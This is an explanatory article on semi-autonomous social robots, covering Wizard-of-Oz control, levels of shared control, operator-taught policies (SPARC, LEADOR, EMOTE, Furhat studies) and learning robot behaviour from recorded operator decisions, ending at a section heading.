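# Semi-autonomous robot operation and learning robot behaviour from human operators

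## From remote control to shared control

In semi-autonomous operation, a social robot and a human operator share the job of choosing what the robot does next. For example, a small humanoid robot might sit beside a child who is playing a touchscreen game about food chains. When the child drags an eagle onto a mouse, the eagle eats it, and a tablet across the room shows the operator the robot's proposal, "congratulate the child". If the operator does nothing, the robot speaks a moment later. The operator can also choose a different action, such as giving a hint, because the child has been guessing and happened to be right this time. The robot stores each decision with the situation in the game and draws on it for later proposals.

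The operator is whoever controls or supervises the robot, and the user is the person the robot interacts with, here the child. A domain expert is an operator who knows the work, such as a teacher or therapist, and doesn't need to know robotics. A proposal is an action that the robot shows the operator before carrying it out. Passive acceptance means that the robot carries out the action because the operator did not cancel it within a set time. An intervention occurs when the operator cancels or replaces the action.

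In many studies of social robots, the tablet shows no proposals. The operator chooses every action from out of sight, and the child believes the robot is acting on its own. Researchers call this method Wizard of Oz, after the man behind the curtain in the story, and often call the operator the wizard. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021), in *LEADOR*, a method for designing robots together with domain experts, say Wizard of Oz is popular mainly because having a person decide keeps the robot's behaviour suited to the situation at all times. This is very important in therapy. Wizard of Oz also lets researchers study how people react to a robot that nobody yet knows how to automate.

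Remote control requires the operator's full attention. Throughout the session, someone has to watch the child, decide when the robot should act and press the button within a second or two. Each robot needs its own operator, so a clinic that runs its robot this way saves no therapist's time. Winkle and colleagues imagine a gym with a robot coach at every treadmill and one human instructor looking after them all, which is impossible if each robot needs a hidden operator. When the study ends, the robot can also do no more by itself than it could on the first day.

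Engineers usually interview domain experts and turn the answers into rules. This works poorly when the skill is hard to put into words. A good therapist, for example, reacts to a particular client in the moment and may not be able to say afterwards what the rule was. Another approach is to record people dealing with each other, such as a shopkeeper with a customer, and have the robot copy the shopkeeper. But Winkle and colleagues point out that people may follow different social norms with a robot than with each other. Wizard-of-Oz sessions partly avoid both problems, because the expert doesn't have to explain anything and the decisions come from real encounters with the robot. The operator's work also produces a record of what a competent person would have the robot do and when.

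### State, action, policy, demonstration

A robot can learn from that record only if the record takes a definite form, and four terms describe it.

The *state* is the set of measured or estimated values from which the robot chooses an action. For the food-chain tutor, it might include the distance between two animals on the screen and the number of seconds since the child last moved one. The robot has to estimate some useful values because it cannot measure them directly. *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling* (Jacq, Johal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that points at an object. If the child looks at the robot's hand and never at the object, the child probably did not understand the gesture. The state can then include the estimated probability that the child understood.

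The *action space* is the full list of actions the robot can perform. The tutor's actions are encouragements, congratulations, hints and reminders of the rules. These actions are high-level. When the operator presses "congratulate", the robot's software supplies the words and the movement.

A *policy* is a function π that maps each state in *S*, the set of possible states, to an action in *A*, the action space. In state *s*, the robot performs π(*s*). A programmer can write a policy by hand ("two seconds after an animal eats, congratulate"), or a learning algorithm can produce one from examples.

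A *demonstration* is a recorded pair (*s*, *a*) of a state and the action the operator chose in it. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues use the word for a whole set of these pairs in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, but here it means a single pair. A session with *n* decisions yields *n* demonstrations, (*s*₁, *a*₁) to (*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ). The learning problem is to find a policy π that agrees with most of them and also, which is harder, produces sensible actions in states that none of them contains.

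In the opening scene, the operator chose a hint over a congratulation because the child had been guessing. The robot can learn this connection if the state includes a count of recent wrong moves. Without that count, the robot's record contains two identical states with different actions, and no policy of this form can match both.

### Three stages

Jacq and colleagues set out the path from remote control to autonomy in three short lines. Their robot belongs to a project called CoWriter, in which a child who struggles with handwriting teaches a robot that writes even worse. Most of what such a robot decides is minor. Some decisions are not: stopping an activity and switching to another can frustrate a child who was absorbed in it. The right conditions for a switch are, in their view, impossible to assess directly, so the robot has to learn them, and it should not learn them by trying things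 out on children. They therefore propose to begin with a person and withdraw the person by steps:

1. Wizard of Oz: a person makes the decisions, and the robot learns.
2. Mixed initiative: the robot makes suggestions, and a person agrees or disagrees.
3. Autonomous: the robot makes the decisions.

This is a proposal, and the paper reports no trial of the architecture it describes. It gives no criterion for moving from one stage to the next. It also doesn't specify whether all the robot's behaviours advance together, or whether congratulating the child could reach the third stage while switching activities stays at the first. Nor does it mention learning after the first stage, although an operator who agrees or disagrees with the robot is producing the kind of information a learner needs. Still, it contains the essential idea of a middle stage that protects the child from the robot's mistakes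 and lets the operator see what the robot would have done.

### Older accounts of shared control

The idea of a middle ground between manual control and full automation is much older than social robots. It comes in large part from undersea work, where sending a diver was dangerous and the remote-controlled vehicles of the 1970s were clumsy. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control such vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Later writers took a scale of ten levels from this report. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it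 acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person afterwards only on request, and at level 9 only when its own program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the person.

The three stages fit this ladder fairly well. Wizard-of-Oz control is level 1, at least for decisions. The middle stage covers levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the robot waits for the operator's approval and stays silent if the operator looks away, whereas at level 6 it speaks unless the operator objects. Supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses its actions while a person watches and can override it, starts around level 7.

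Engineers in the undersea field also distinguished *sharing* control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from *trading* it, where one hands the task over to the other. An arm built at MIT is an example of trading. The operator guided the arm through unscrewing a nut and stored the steps as a program. The program turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance. If the resistance was above a threshold, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. The operator could start the program with one button and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. The program was a simple policy, in which a measured value decided the next action and the operator could intervene. It did not learn, because the operator wrote the rule and taking back control did not change it.

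A single ladder of automation levels does not show that a machine can automate some functions more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave each of four functions its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Under this model, even the Wizard-of-Oz tutor is partly automatic, because the touchscreen logs the child's moves and the robot performs its own gestures. The operator works out whether the child is stuck and decides what to do about it. Semi-autonomous operation mostly concerns the decision, though a robot cannot take that over without also taking over some of the analysis behind it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, which applies to every later stage. An operator who approves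 proposals has a different job from one who makes all the choices, and might be worse at it.

Jacq and colleagues took the name of their second stage, mixed initiative, from research on computer interfaces. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* addressed a dispute between researchers who wanted better tools for people to operate directly and those who wanted software that acts on people's behalf. He argued for combining the two, using as his example LookOut, a program that helped schedule meetings. *Outlook/Mica*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, lists his first four principles: automate only where automation adds significant value, allow for uncertainty about what the person wants, consider the person's attention when timing a service, and choose the action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainty. Mutlu's teaching slides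 put expected utility at the centre of the framework.

Suppose the robot estimates a probability *p* that a congratulation is right at this moment, and that a well-placed one is worth 1, a misplaced one −4 and silence 0. (These numbers are invented.) Speaking without asking is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which beats silence only when *p* is above 0.8. If the robot can first propose the congratulation to an operator who always judges correctly, and the attention this takes is valued at 0.2, proposing is worth *p* − 0.2 on average. It beats silence when *p* is above 0.2, and it beats speaking without asking until *p* reaches 0.95. An operator who is reliable and easy to ask therefore leads the robot to propose more often and act on its own less often. If the operator is busy, asking is more disruptive, and the range of *p* in which proposing is best shrinks. If the operator approves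 bad proposals, much of the reason for asking disappears.

Baraka and colleagues call a system human-driven if the person steps in when it seems necessary, robot-driven if the robot asks, and hybrid if either can start the exchange. The food-chain tutor is hybrid because the operator can respond to the robot's proposals or send it a hint that it never proposed.

### Two routes to autonomy

There are two ways to get from the operator's decisions to a policy, and they differ in when the learning happens.

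A robot can learn from its operator after Wizard-of-Oz sessions or during them. In the first approach, the operator runs the sessions as usual while the software logs every state and action, and an algorithm afterwards fits a policy to the logs. Researchers call this learning from the wizard. In the second approach, the robot learns from the operator's approvals and corrections as they arrive. SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the method behind the food-chain tutor that Winkle and colleagues describe, works this way.

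Learning from logs leaves the Wizard-of-Oz session unchanged, which suits a busy therapist, and lets engineers try several algorithms on the same data. Winkle and colleagues object that the operator has no learned behaviour to observe during the sessions, so nobody can tell when the robot has seen enough examples. The policy can be properly examined only after learning is complete, and the robot may then meet real users with few safeguards.

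During live learning, each of the robot's proposals shows the operator something about what it has learned so far. An operator who notices that the robot rarely offers hints can give more of them. Baraka and colleagues include this loop in their definition of interactive learning, which requires that the person influence the robot's behaviour and that the robot act in ways that influence the person's input. Learning from finished logs does not meet the second condition.

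The live route also gives the robot more varied information. The robot gets a demonstration when the operator acts unprompted, and a correction when the operator replaces one of its proposals. From a correction, it learns that one action was wrong and another was right in the same state. Baraka and colleagues call a bare yes or no an evaluation. An evaluation takes almost no effort to give, but a no rules out only one action and doesn't show which of the others is right.

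However, the team has to build a learning system and a teaching interface before the first session with a child, which is more work than a Wizard-of-Oz setup needs. The method also assumes that the operator can judge each proposal correctly and quickly. Winkle and colleagues raise a subtler problem with their own work, which is that the proposals may influence the expert. If the same teacher would have chosen different actions, or acted at different moments, without suggestions on the screen, then the robot is partly learning from its own earlier guesses, which the teacher approved but might never have thought of. Logs from ordinary Wizard-of-Oz sessions don't have this problem, which seems to me the best argument for them.

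### Operator, robot and user

In remote control, the operator drives the robot and the robot interacts with the user. In live teaching, the robot still interacts with the user, but it also proposes actions to the operator, who decides whether to accept them. Designers must also choose how the operator and user will interact, and Winkle and colleagues advise doing this early, with the finished robot in mind. If the robot will eventually work alone with a child, the operator should keep out of the activity while teaching. If a professional will always be in the room, the teaching sessions should include that professional's own interactions with the user.

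Their two examples differ in how much the operator interacted with the users. The person who taught the food-chain tutor took no part in the game. The robot gym coach learned from a fitness instructor who kept people safe and gave them advice outside the robot's sessions. The people on the treadmill could see him but did not know how far he was directing the robot, so this arrangement is no longer quite Wizard of Oz. How much the operator and the user interact is separate from how much the robot decides for itself. A therapist can talk to the patient throughout a session with a fully autonomous robot, while the operator of a fully remote-controlled robot may never meet the patient.

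Each member of the triangle also has some picture of the others. The operator forms an idea of what the robot can be trusted with, and the child forms an idea of the robot too. Jacq and colleagues want their robot to keep an explicit model of how the child perceives it. CoWriter depends on the child's perception, because the child keeps teaching only as long as the robot's difficulties are believable. The operator is in a harder position than the child in one respect, because the child watches the robot itself, while the operator has to judge its next action from what the tablet displays.

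## What the operator sees and what the robot can do

An operator who judges proposals on a tablet usually has other information too. They may see the child through a camera, hear what the child says, and remember from last week that this child goes quiet when bored. The robot gets none of this unless its designers add it to the state, just as it needed a count of wrong moves to recognise the child who was guessing.

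### Decisions that rest on missing information

Suppose the food-chain tutor logs only touchscreen events. A child makes one wrong move and then doesn't touch the screen for eight seconds. The operator hears the child sigh and presses "encourage". Another child reaches the same logged state while humming and studying the animals, and the operator keeps the robot silent, so the log contains two different actions for one state.

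Suppose this state comes up ten times, four with a sigh and six without (these numbers are invented). A policy that maps each state to one action must treat all ten cases alike. Its best choice is silence, which agrees with the operator six times but fails every child who sighed. Picking at random in the operator's proportions is worse, because it agrees only 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. In general, a policy's agreement with the operator in state *s* cannot exceed the largest value of *P*(*a* | *s*), which is the share of the operator's most common action there. More sessions would allow a more precise estimate of the 60:40 split, but they would not raise the 60% limit.

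A learner may also rely on a cue that often accompanies the one the operator responded to. If children who sigh have usually been still for a long time, the robot may learn to encourage children after long pauses. It will then be right fairly often, but it will also interrupt children who are thinking.

The obvious fix is to give the robot a sigh detector. Suppose the detector catches three of the four sighs and gives one false alarm in the six other cases. A robot that encourages the child at every alarm would match the operator's choice in eight of the ten cases. But the operator always knew whether the child had sighed, so the log doesn't show how a sensible person would act on an alarm that is wrong a quarter of the time. Such a person might have the robot ask how the game is going, which suits a discouraged child and does no harm to a contented one. The robot can only learn that response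 from an operator who also has to rely on the detector.

### The restricted-perception method

In 2016, Sequeira, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, in *Discovering Social Interaction Strategies for Robots from Restricted-Perception Wizard-of-Oz Studies*, proposed deliberately limiting what the operator can see and do. In a restricted-perception study, the operator sees only the processed signals that the finished robot will have, and chooses only from actions that it can perform. These limits are meant to reduce what roboticists call the correspondence problem, which is that a robot cannot simply copy a human demonstrator's decisions because the two have different senses and bodies.

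The team developed the method for EMOTE, a European project on robot tutors. Two pupils and a small humanoid robot sit at a large touch table and take turns in a game about building a sustainable city. The robot plays as a third member of the group and comments as a tutor would.

The researchers first put a real teacher in the robot's place to find out which signals and actions the robot needed. Thirty-one pupils aged 13 to 15 played the game, some with a teacher and some in groups of three without one. The researchers marked gestures and gaze on the video recordings and interviewed the teachers about their reasoning. They then assembled software to supply the signals. A vision program estimated facial expressions and gaze, microphones identified who was speaking, a speech program picked out a small set of keywords, and the game reported critical moments such as a new level. Another program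 chose the robot's moves in the game so the operator could concentrate on what the robot said and when.

Under these conditions, the operator could not follow an argument about whether to build a factory. The signals might show that one pupil was speaking and that a keyword had come up, so the operator could guess that a discussion was under way. If nobody was speaking, the robot had a chance to step in. One trained expert ran the robot this way for 56 pupils, two at a time, in a school classroom. The software recorded all the signals available to the expert, both at set intervals and whenever the expert triggered a behaviour.

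Restricting what the operator sees reduces their information advantage over the robot but does not remove it. The operator still knows what the game is meant to teach and can guess that a new player will be confused at the start. Sequeira and colleagues accept that nobody can model everything that informs an operator's decisions. Their logs support this, since the same signals led to different behaviours and many behaviours occurred under very different signals.

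Restricting what the operator sees also creates a safety problem. An operator who cannot see the room cannot notice a child in distress, so a second person has to watch.

### From the logs to an autonomous tutor

The researchers built the tutor's controller in two parts. Hand-written rules handled predictable moments, such as explaining the game at the start, announcing the next player and summing up at the end. A mapping learned from the operator's logs handled remarks that were hard to write rules for.

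The team reduced every signal in the logs to on or off and created a new example each time a signal changed. They labelled an example "do nothing" if the operator had not acted, which was the case for about 90% of examples. Standard learning algorithms scored poorly on this data. Training only on the moments when the operator had acted raised the scores, but the resulting models always chose some action and would have made the robot interrupt constantly. The team therefore stored two sets of signal patterns for each behaviour, one from when the operator had used it and one from when the operator had not. The robot could then stay silent when the evidence for a behaviour was weak.

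The result was a cautious tutor that reproduced the operator's most consistent habits. Such a learner tends to drop decisions that depended on hidden information, because they look inconsistent in the log, and these may include the operator's most perceptive decisions. In classroom trials, the researchers found that the autonomous tutor missed some emotional subtleties. They fixed this by adding the pair's shared mood to the state, using a module that estimated it from both pupils' faces.

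Seventy-eight high-school students then rated the tutor on five-point scales in one of three forms: autonomous, run by a restricted operator, or run by an operator with a full view. The autonomous tutor seemed less lively (3.35, against 3.78 for the restricted operator and 3.76 for the unrestricted one) and less likeable (4.23, against 4.46 and 4.56). Engagement and perceived empathy did not differ significantly. Sequeira and colleagues take the similar ratings as a success for the method. This is too generous, because the autonomous tutor had the lowest average on engagement and on both empathy scales, and the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The ratings do support the narrower claim that restricting the operator's view did little harm in this game, since pupils rated the two operated robots almost equally.

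*Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the tutor helped 63 pupils learn at a school. They played in pairs with the full "empathic" robot, in pairs with a reduced version, or in threes with no robot. Neither a factual test nor a written exercise showed a significant difference between the groups. Average factual scores fell in all three conditions, from 9.29 to 7.90 out of 12 with the empathic robot.

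The pupils' conversation did differ. Comments in which a pupil objected or took a stance made up 25% of the coded comments with the empathic robot, 18% with no robot and 12% with the reduced one. This is weak evidence, because the overall test only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05) and treated the comments as independent although they came from 28 groups of pupils talking to each other. In a two-month follow-up with four sessions, 18 pupils showed no gain in factual knowledge. They did change how they played, upgrading existing buildings more often, but the follow-up had no comparison group.

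The field study also cannot show whether learning from the operator helped. The reduced robot ran on the hand-written rules alone, without the learned mapping. It also lacked the mood estimate, the memory of earlier sessions and some adjustments of voice and gaze, and any of these could explain the difference in conversation.

### The cost to a conversation

A late remark does much more damage in a conversation than in a turn-based game, which has pauses between turns. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, compared three operator interfaces for Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. After an hour's practice, five novice operators, all with some experience of performing, each talked through the robot with five users, once per interface. This produced 75 five-minute conversations about dilemmas such as whether to allow robot judges.

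With the restricted screen, the operator saw an automatic transcript of the user's speech and video from a fixed camera, and pressed buttons to select prepared remarks. The unrestricted screen added live sound. In virtual reality, the operator wore a headset with a three-dimensional view and live sound, and spoke freely in their own voice while the robot copied their gaze and facial expressions.

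| | Restricted screen | Unrestricted screen | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before the robot replied | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Turn changes where the robot interrupted the user | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| User's speaking time per conversation | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Users' overall rating of the robot (out of 5) | 2.78 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| Operators' workload (higher is more demanding) | 3.18 | 3.09 | 4.04 |
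| Operators' usability score (out of 100) | 38 | 62 | 43 |

Users preferred the robot on almost every measure when operators controlled it through virtual reality. With the restricted screen, users waited nearly seven seconds for a reply, and the robot still interrupted them more often than when operators used virtual reality. Several operators found the screen frustrating because the transcripts contained errors and gave little help with timing. Two said they felt rude when they cut users off.

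Virtual reality changed several things at once, including the operator's view, the freedom to improvise and the robot's voice. The voice may account for much of the preference for virtual reality. Asked afterwards, 42% of users suspected that a person was controlling that version, and about half of those pointed to its voice. The two screen versions differ only in live sound, so comparing them shows its effect more clearly. Hearing the user affected timing far more than the headset did. Adding sound cut the silence by four seconds and raised the overall rating by half a point, while moving from there to virtual reality cut the silence by only another 0.4 seconds, which was not significant.

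The headset was also the most demanding interface for the operators. Two had trouble remembering the discussion points without buttons to prompt them, and one felt overwhelmed by the effort to perform. These are only impressions from five operators. Miniota and colleagues expect longer training to help. One operator felt more comfortable when unable to hear the user, but guessed that users would feel the opposite.

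This screen was less restricted than the one in EMOTE because it still showed operators live video. They could therefore respond to a frown that the robot might be unable to detect. A screen limited to processed signals might well produce a worse conversation than the one in the table.

Designers therefore have to trade off natural interaction against data the robot can learn from. Miniota and colleagues argue for virtual reality partly because it records natural speech, gaze and expression for use in future robots. A robot can use those recordings only if its own sensors register what the operator was reacting to, and only if it can compose speech, since no fixed list of actions contains an operator's improvised sentences. Logs from restricted operation fit a small state and a short action list, but they show how people behave with a slow and clumsy partner. Users of the restricted version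 spoke least, so a robot that learned from them would learn how people behave when they have partly given up on the conversation.

The pace of the activity seems the best guide to the choice. For a turn-taking game, restricting the operator to what the robot perceives seems to have little downside and makes the log easier to learn from. For free conversation, live sound with prepared remarks is a reasonable compromise, and the operators found it the most usable interface. Sequeira and colleagues wrote in 2016 that accurate speech interpretation was far from commonly available, but a robot's perception can improve after a study ends. Designers who use live sound should therefore keep the recordings. Engineers with better software can extract new signals from a recording, which they cannot do with a list of keywords.

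### Choosing the action list

The buttons also limit what the robot can learn. If "ask how it is going" is not on the list, no operator can demonstrate it.

Designers choose how much each action includes. In one behaviour of the EMOTE tutor, the robot looks at the game, makes a sad gesture and says that the city's population is unhappy. It then glances at one pupil, says that this is worrying, glances at the other and asks what they can do. All of this counts as a single action, so the robot has to learn only when to use it. If the operator controlled the words, gaze and gestures separately, they would have to make half a dozen decisions in a few seconds, and the robot would need examples of each. But the operator cannot produce the worried glance without the speech unless the designers make it a separate action.

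A longer list of actions also takes more time to search and spreads the demonstrations more thinly. Forty decisions give an average of five examples per action if there are eight actions, but only one if there are forty. Real use is more uneven, and in the EMOTE logs many behaviours had only a few examples. If the list is too short, an operator who wants to say something that is missing will press the closest match, and the log will record that substitute as the right answer.

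To limit the number of buttons, the screens in the Furhat study combined ten permanent buttons with up to four that changed with the stage of the conversation. The permanent buttons covered moves that suit any topic, such as agreeing or asking the user to repeat something, and each had several wordings so that the robot did not repeat itself. Operators could also type their own sentences, but this caused a delay. A policy that chooses from the action list cannot learn to produce these typed sentences, though designers can use them to see what the list lacks.

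The list of actions also needs to include silence, since a tutor that speaks at the wrong moment breaks the flow of the activity. Silence is hard to learn from because the log doesn't show whether the operator judged it best or was still looking for the right button when the moment passed.

Designers face a similar choice over the state. Every added signal can separate situations that used to look identical, like the two children with the same touchscreen history. But twenty on/off signals allow just over a million combinations (2²⁰), and the operator will demonstrate only a tiny fraction of them. The useful signals are those the operator's decisions depend on, so it makes sense to involve the operator in choosing them.

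### Experts as designers: the five steps of LEADOR

For the food-chain tutor, researchers defined the state and the actions from their own experience, without involving teachers. For the robot gym coach, the researchers and the fitness instructor worked out the specification in what Winkle and colleagues call a negotiation. The instructor named the inputs and actions he thought the robot should have, and the researchers told him what was feasible. He asked for inputs on each person's engagement, performance, and motivation or personality, because his own decisions depended on them.

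This closes the information gap by giving the robot more of the operator's information, whereas EMOTE gave the operator less information. It works only for things that the expert can name and the robot can measure. The instructor could see the people on the treadmill throughout, so the log did not include anything he responded to without realising it.

LEADOR, short for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, turns this way of working into five steps:

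1. **Problem definition.** Researchers study the place where the robot will work and let the people concerned influence what it is for, through observation, interviews and group discussions.
2. **Interaction design.** Researchers and experts choose the robot and the activity, often with role play or simple prototypes. They also settle what part the expert will play once the robot is finished.
3. **System specification.** They jointly define the robot's inputs, its actions and the screen or other tools for teaching it.
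4. **Technical implementation.** Engineers build the sensing, the actions, a program that can represent the policy, and the teaching tools. The policy can come from a learning algorithm or from rules that the expert edits directly.
5. **Real-world deployment.** The expert teaches the robot while it works with real users in its intended setting, until the expert is confident that it can act alone.

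From the third step on, the method differs from ordinary participatory design, in which experts advise and engineers program. The engineers build a system for teaching, and the expert uses it to create the robot's behaviour. Winkle and colleagues report that the design work with the instructor for the gym coach took six sessions and about twelve and a half hours, and that he also supplied all the robot's dialogue. A poor specification can waste much more of an expert's time than that, because inputs the system never recorded can't be recovered and an action added late starts with no demonstrations.

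The evidence for the third step is weaker than the argument for it. Winkle and colleagues derived LEADOR from the two projects after completing them, and only the gym coach project involved an expert from the start. Neither project compared a specification designed with an expert against one that researchers wrote alone.

An expert's first list will probably be incomplete, and asking about specific cases may draw out more than general questions do. After the EMOTE recordings, Sequeira and colleagues picked out the behaviours that their learned mapping predicted least reliably and asked the operator about them. Depending on the answer, they could collect more examples or write a rule by hand. With the two children, the designers might have learned from the same question that they needed a microphone.

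## Learning from recorded operator decisions

Miniota and colleagues note that researchers often discard the operator's data after a Wizard-of-Oz study. Learning from the wizard uses that data to train a policy that the robot can follow without an operator.

The name "Learning from the Wizard" comes from a group at the MIT Media Lab, whose project web page lists a workshop proposal from 2014. *Learning from the Wizard* (Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal, 2016) described the working system and an experiment with children. An earlier robot from Breazeal's group had learned to complete simple tasks almost by itself, but its makers judged its social behaviour unsuccessful. It was therefore an open question whether a robot could learn good social behaviour from recorded decisions.

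In the 2016 study, each child, aged four to eight, sat opposite a small expressive robot with a tablet between them. Tapping leaves on the screen dropped pigment into a birdbath, where the child could mix colours or wash everything away. The robot had 30 actions. Fifteen were short emotional utterances with a matching movement, and five made the robot lean in and trigger something in the game. Eight asked for a colour ("Red?!"), one said "Now you go", and the last was to do nothing. In each session, either the operator or the learned policy chose all of the robot's actions.

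### From a log to training rows

Here is an invented stretch of such a session:

- 41.2 s: the operator presses "Green?!" and the robot asks for green.
- 44.0 s: the child adds yellow.
- 46.3 s: the child adds blue, and the bath turns green.
- 47.1 s: the operator presses "celebrate".

A learning algorithm needs every row of data to have the same columns, so the software divides the session into 100-millisecond steps and computes the state at each step. Knox and colleagues used 122 values, or features, including the colour of the bath, the last thing the child and the robot each did, and how long ago. The example here needs only four.

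| Time | Bath | Colour requested | Since child's last action | Since robot's last action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.2 s | yellow | green | 2.2 s | 5.0 s | do nothing |
| 46.3 s | green | green | 0.0 s | 5.1 s | do nothing |
| 46.4 s | green | green | 0.1 s | 5.2 s | do nothing |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 47.0 s | green | green | 0.7 s | 5.8 s | do nothing |
| 47.1 s | green | green | 0.8 s | 5.9 s | celebrate |
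| 47.2 s | green | green | 0.9 s | 0.1 s | do nothing |

Each row is a demonstration. The label is the action the operator triggered in the preceding tenth of a second, and "do nothing" counts as an action. The features have to describe the moment before the button press. Otherwise the row for 47.1 s would show that the robot had acted 0.0 seconds ago, and the algorithm would learn to infer the label from that value.

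Roboticists call the next step behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. Knox and colleagues built their predictor from logistic regressions, simple models that answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. Each feature *f*ⱼ gets a weight *w*ⱼ, and the probability of "yes" is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*f*₁ + … + *w*₁₂₂*f*₁₂₂)),

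where *b* is a constant. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. With 122 features and some buttons that the operator hardly ever pressed, it can easily find absurd ones. If all three requests for purple happened to come while the child was leaning left, leaning left would get an enormous weight. The researchers therefore used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so that a weight becomes large only if many rows support it.

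A single yes-or-no model cannot choose among 30 actions, so they arranged several in a hierarchy. Their two-page paper doesn't describe the levels, but a natural arrangement would be to decide first whether to act, then what kind of action to take, then which one. The probability of each action would be the product of the probabilities at each level. If these are 0.12, 0.8 and 0.75 for celebrating, the robot celebrates in that tenth of a second with probability 0.12 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.072.

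A weighted sum also limits what the policy can express. The robot should celebrate a green bath if it asked for green, but not if it asked for orange. Separate weights for the bath colour and the requested colour cannot represent "these two match" for every colour, so the designers have to compute the match as a separate feature.

### When most of the data is waiting

Between 41.2 and 47.1 seconds, the software writes 60 rows, of which two contain an action and 58 contain "do nothing". Whole sessions are similarly unbalanced. If the operator presses 100 buttons in a ten-minute session, the software writes 6,000 rows. A predictor that always predicts "do nothing" would be right for 5,900 of them, or 98.3%, but a robot that followed it would not move during the session.

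A robot that performs all 100 of the operator's actions, each 0.2 seconds late, scores worse than the motionless robot, even though no child would notice the delay. When accuracy is counted row by row, each late action produces two errors, one where the operator acted and the robot didn't, and one where the robot acted and the operator didn't. That makes 200 wrong rows and an accuracy of 96.7%.

Accuracy per row is nearly useless here. Recall and precision are better measures. Recall is the share of the operator's actions that the model also takes, so it is zero for a robot that never moves. Precision is the share of the model's actions that match one of the operator's. Both should allow a timing difference of perhaps a second.

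The same imbalance affects how the robot should use the model's output. In the table, eight rows with a green bath are labelled "do nothing" before the ninth is labelled "celebrate". The operator had probably decided by then and was reaching for the button, but the log does not distinguish reaching from hesitating. A model given only the two colours would estimate the chance of celebrating at each step as one in nine, about 11%, so a robot that always took the most probable action would never celebrate.

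Knox and colleagues had the robot choose its action at random ten times a second, weighted by the predicted probabilities. With an 11% chance per draw, the celebration comes on the ninth draw on average, which matches the operator's timing. The robot moves here because the choice is random, whereas with the sighing child, random choice only lowered its agreement with the operator.

Drawing actions at random from the model's probabilities has drawbacks, though. If the probability of celebrating stayed at 11% per draw, three celebrations in ten would come within 0.2 seconds of the colour change, faster than a person could have pressed the button, and about 3% would take longer than three seconds. Giving the model the time since the child's last action helps, because it can then keep the probability low at first and raise it later. The time since the robot's last action matters even more. The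 bath is still green after the celebration, so without a record of what it has just done, the robot would soon celebrate again and keep repeating it. Small errors also add up at ten draws a second. A misplaced sad noise with a probability of only 0.001 per draw would occur about six times in a ten-minute session.

Another common remedy is to discard most of the waiting rows before training. If 100 rows of each kind remain, the algorithm can no longer do well by always predicting "do nothing". But the resulting probabilities are those of an operator who acts half the time, and a robot that chose actions by sampling from them would act about five times a second, a milder form of the EMOTE team's problem with constant interruptions. Engineers can correct the probabilities by dividing the odds of acting by 59, the factor by which they reduced the waiting rows (from 5,900 to 100). A predicted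 probability of 50% (odds of 1) then becomes 1.7% (odds of 1/59).

### The 2016 experiment

The training data came from recordings of 29 children with the human-operated robot. The MIT Media Lab reports 37 participants for this phase, so some sessions may have been unusable. Knox and colleagues then randomly assigned another 85 children to play with the tablet alone, with the human-operated robot, or with the robot running the learned policy.

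The researchers compared the three groups on 11 measures of the children's behaviour. Because a few of that many comparisons will look significant by chance, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Compared with children who had only the tablet, children who played with a robot were more likely to volunteer to play longer, produced complex colours with more of their taps, smiled more, and looked down at the screen less. None of the 11 measures differed significantly between the two robots. The researchers judged that the learned robot had picked up much of the operator's approach, and it often celebrated when a child made the colour it had asked for.

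The result doesn't establish that the learned robot was as good as the operated one, because a significance test in a small study can easily miss a real difference. The paper reports neither the group sizes nor the size of the differences, but an even split would put about 28 children in each group. If the operated robot really did make children smile more, by half a standard deviation, a single test with groups of that size would miss the difference more often than it found it. Correcting for 11 measures would make a miss even more likely.

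To show that two robots are equivalent, researchers have to name in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant and show that the data rule out anything bigger. With 28 children per group, even an observed difference of zero would be consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.45 standard deviations in either direction. Reducing that limit to 0.2 would take roughly 135 children per group.

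The same small groups did show differences between the tablet and the robots. Any loss from using the learned policy was too small to cancel the benefit of having a robot present. Knox and colleagues conclude much the same, and I think the data support it.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from learning, because the experiment did not include a robot with a simpler policy. A robot that made cheerful noises at random, about as often as the operator did, might also have made four-year-olds smile and stay longer. If it had done as well as the other two, these measures would have detected no benefit from the 122 features.

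Another experimenter asked the children whether a person had been controlling the robot. Of those who had met the learned robot, 52.8% thought so, against 47.2% of those who had met the operated one. Knox and colleagues liken this to a Turing test restricted to 30 actions. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the scoring pushes them towards it, since "undecided" and "both" counted as half a vote for each side. The children evidently couldn't tell the robots apart by this question, though children this young may not have had much idea how a robot would behave in either case.

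According to the web page, children also treated the learned robot more like a peer and were more likely to want to play with it again. If the comparison is with the operated robot, the paper does not support this claim, as it found no significant difference between the two robots.

### Asking for fewer decisions

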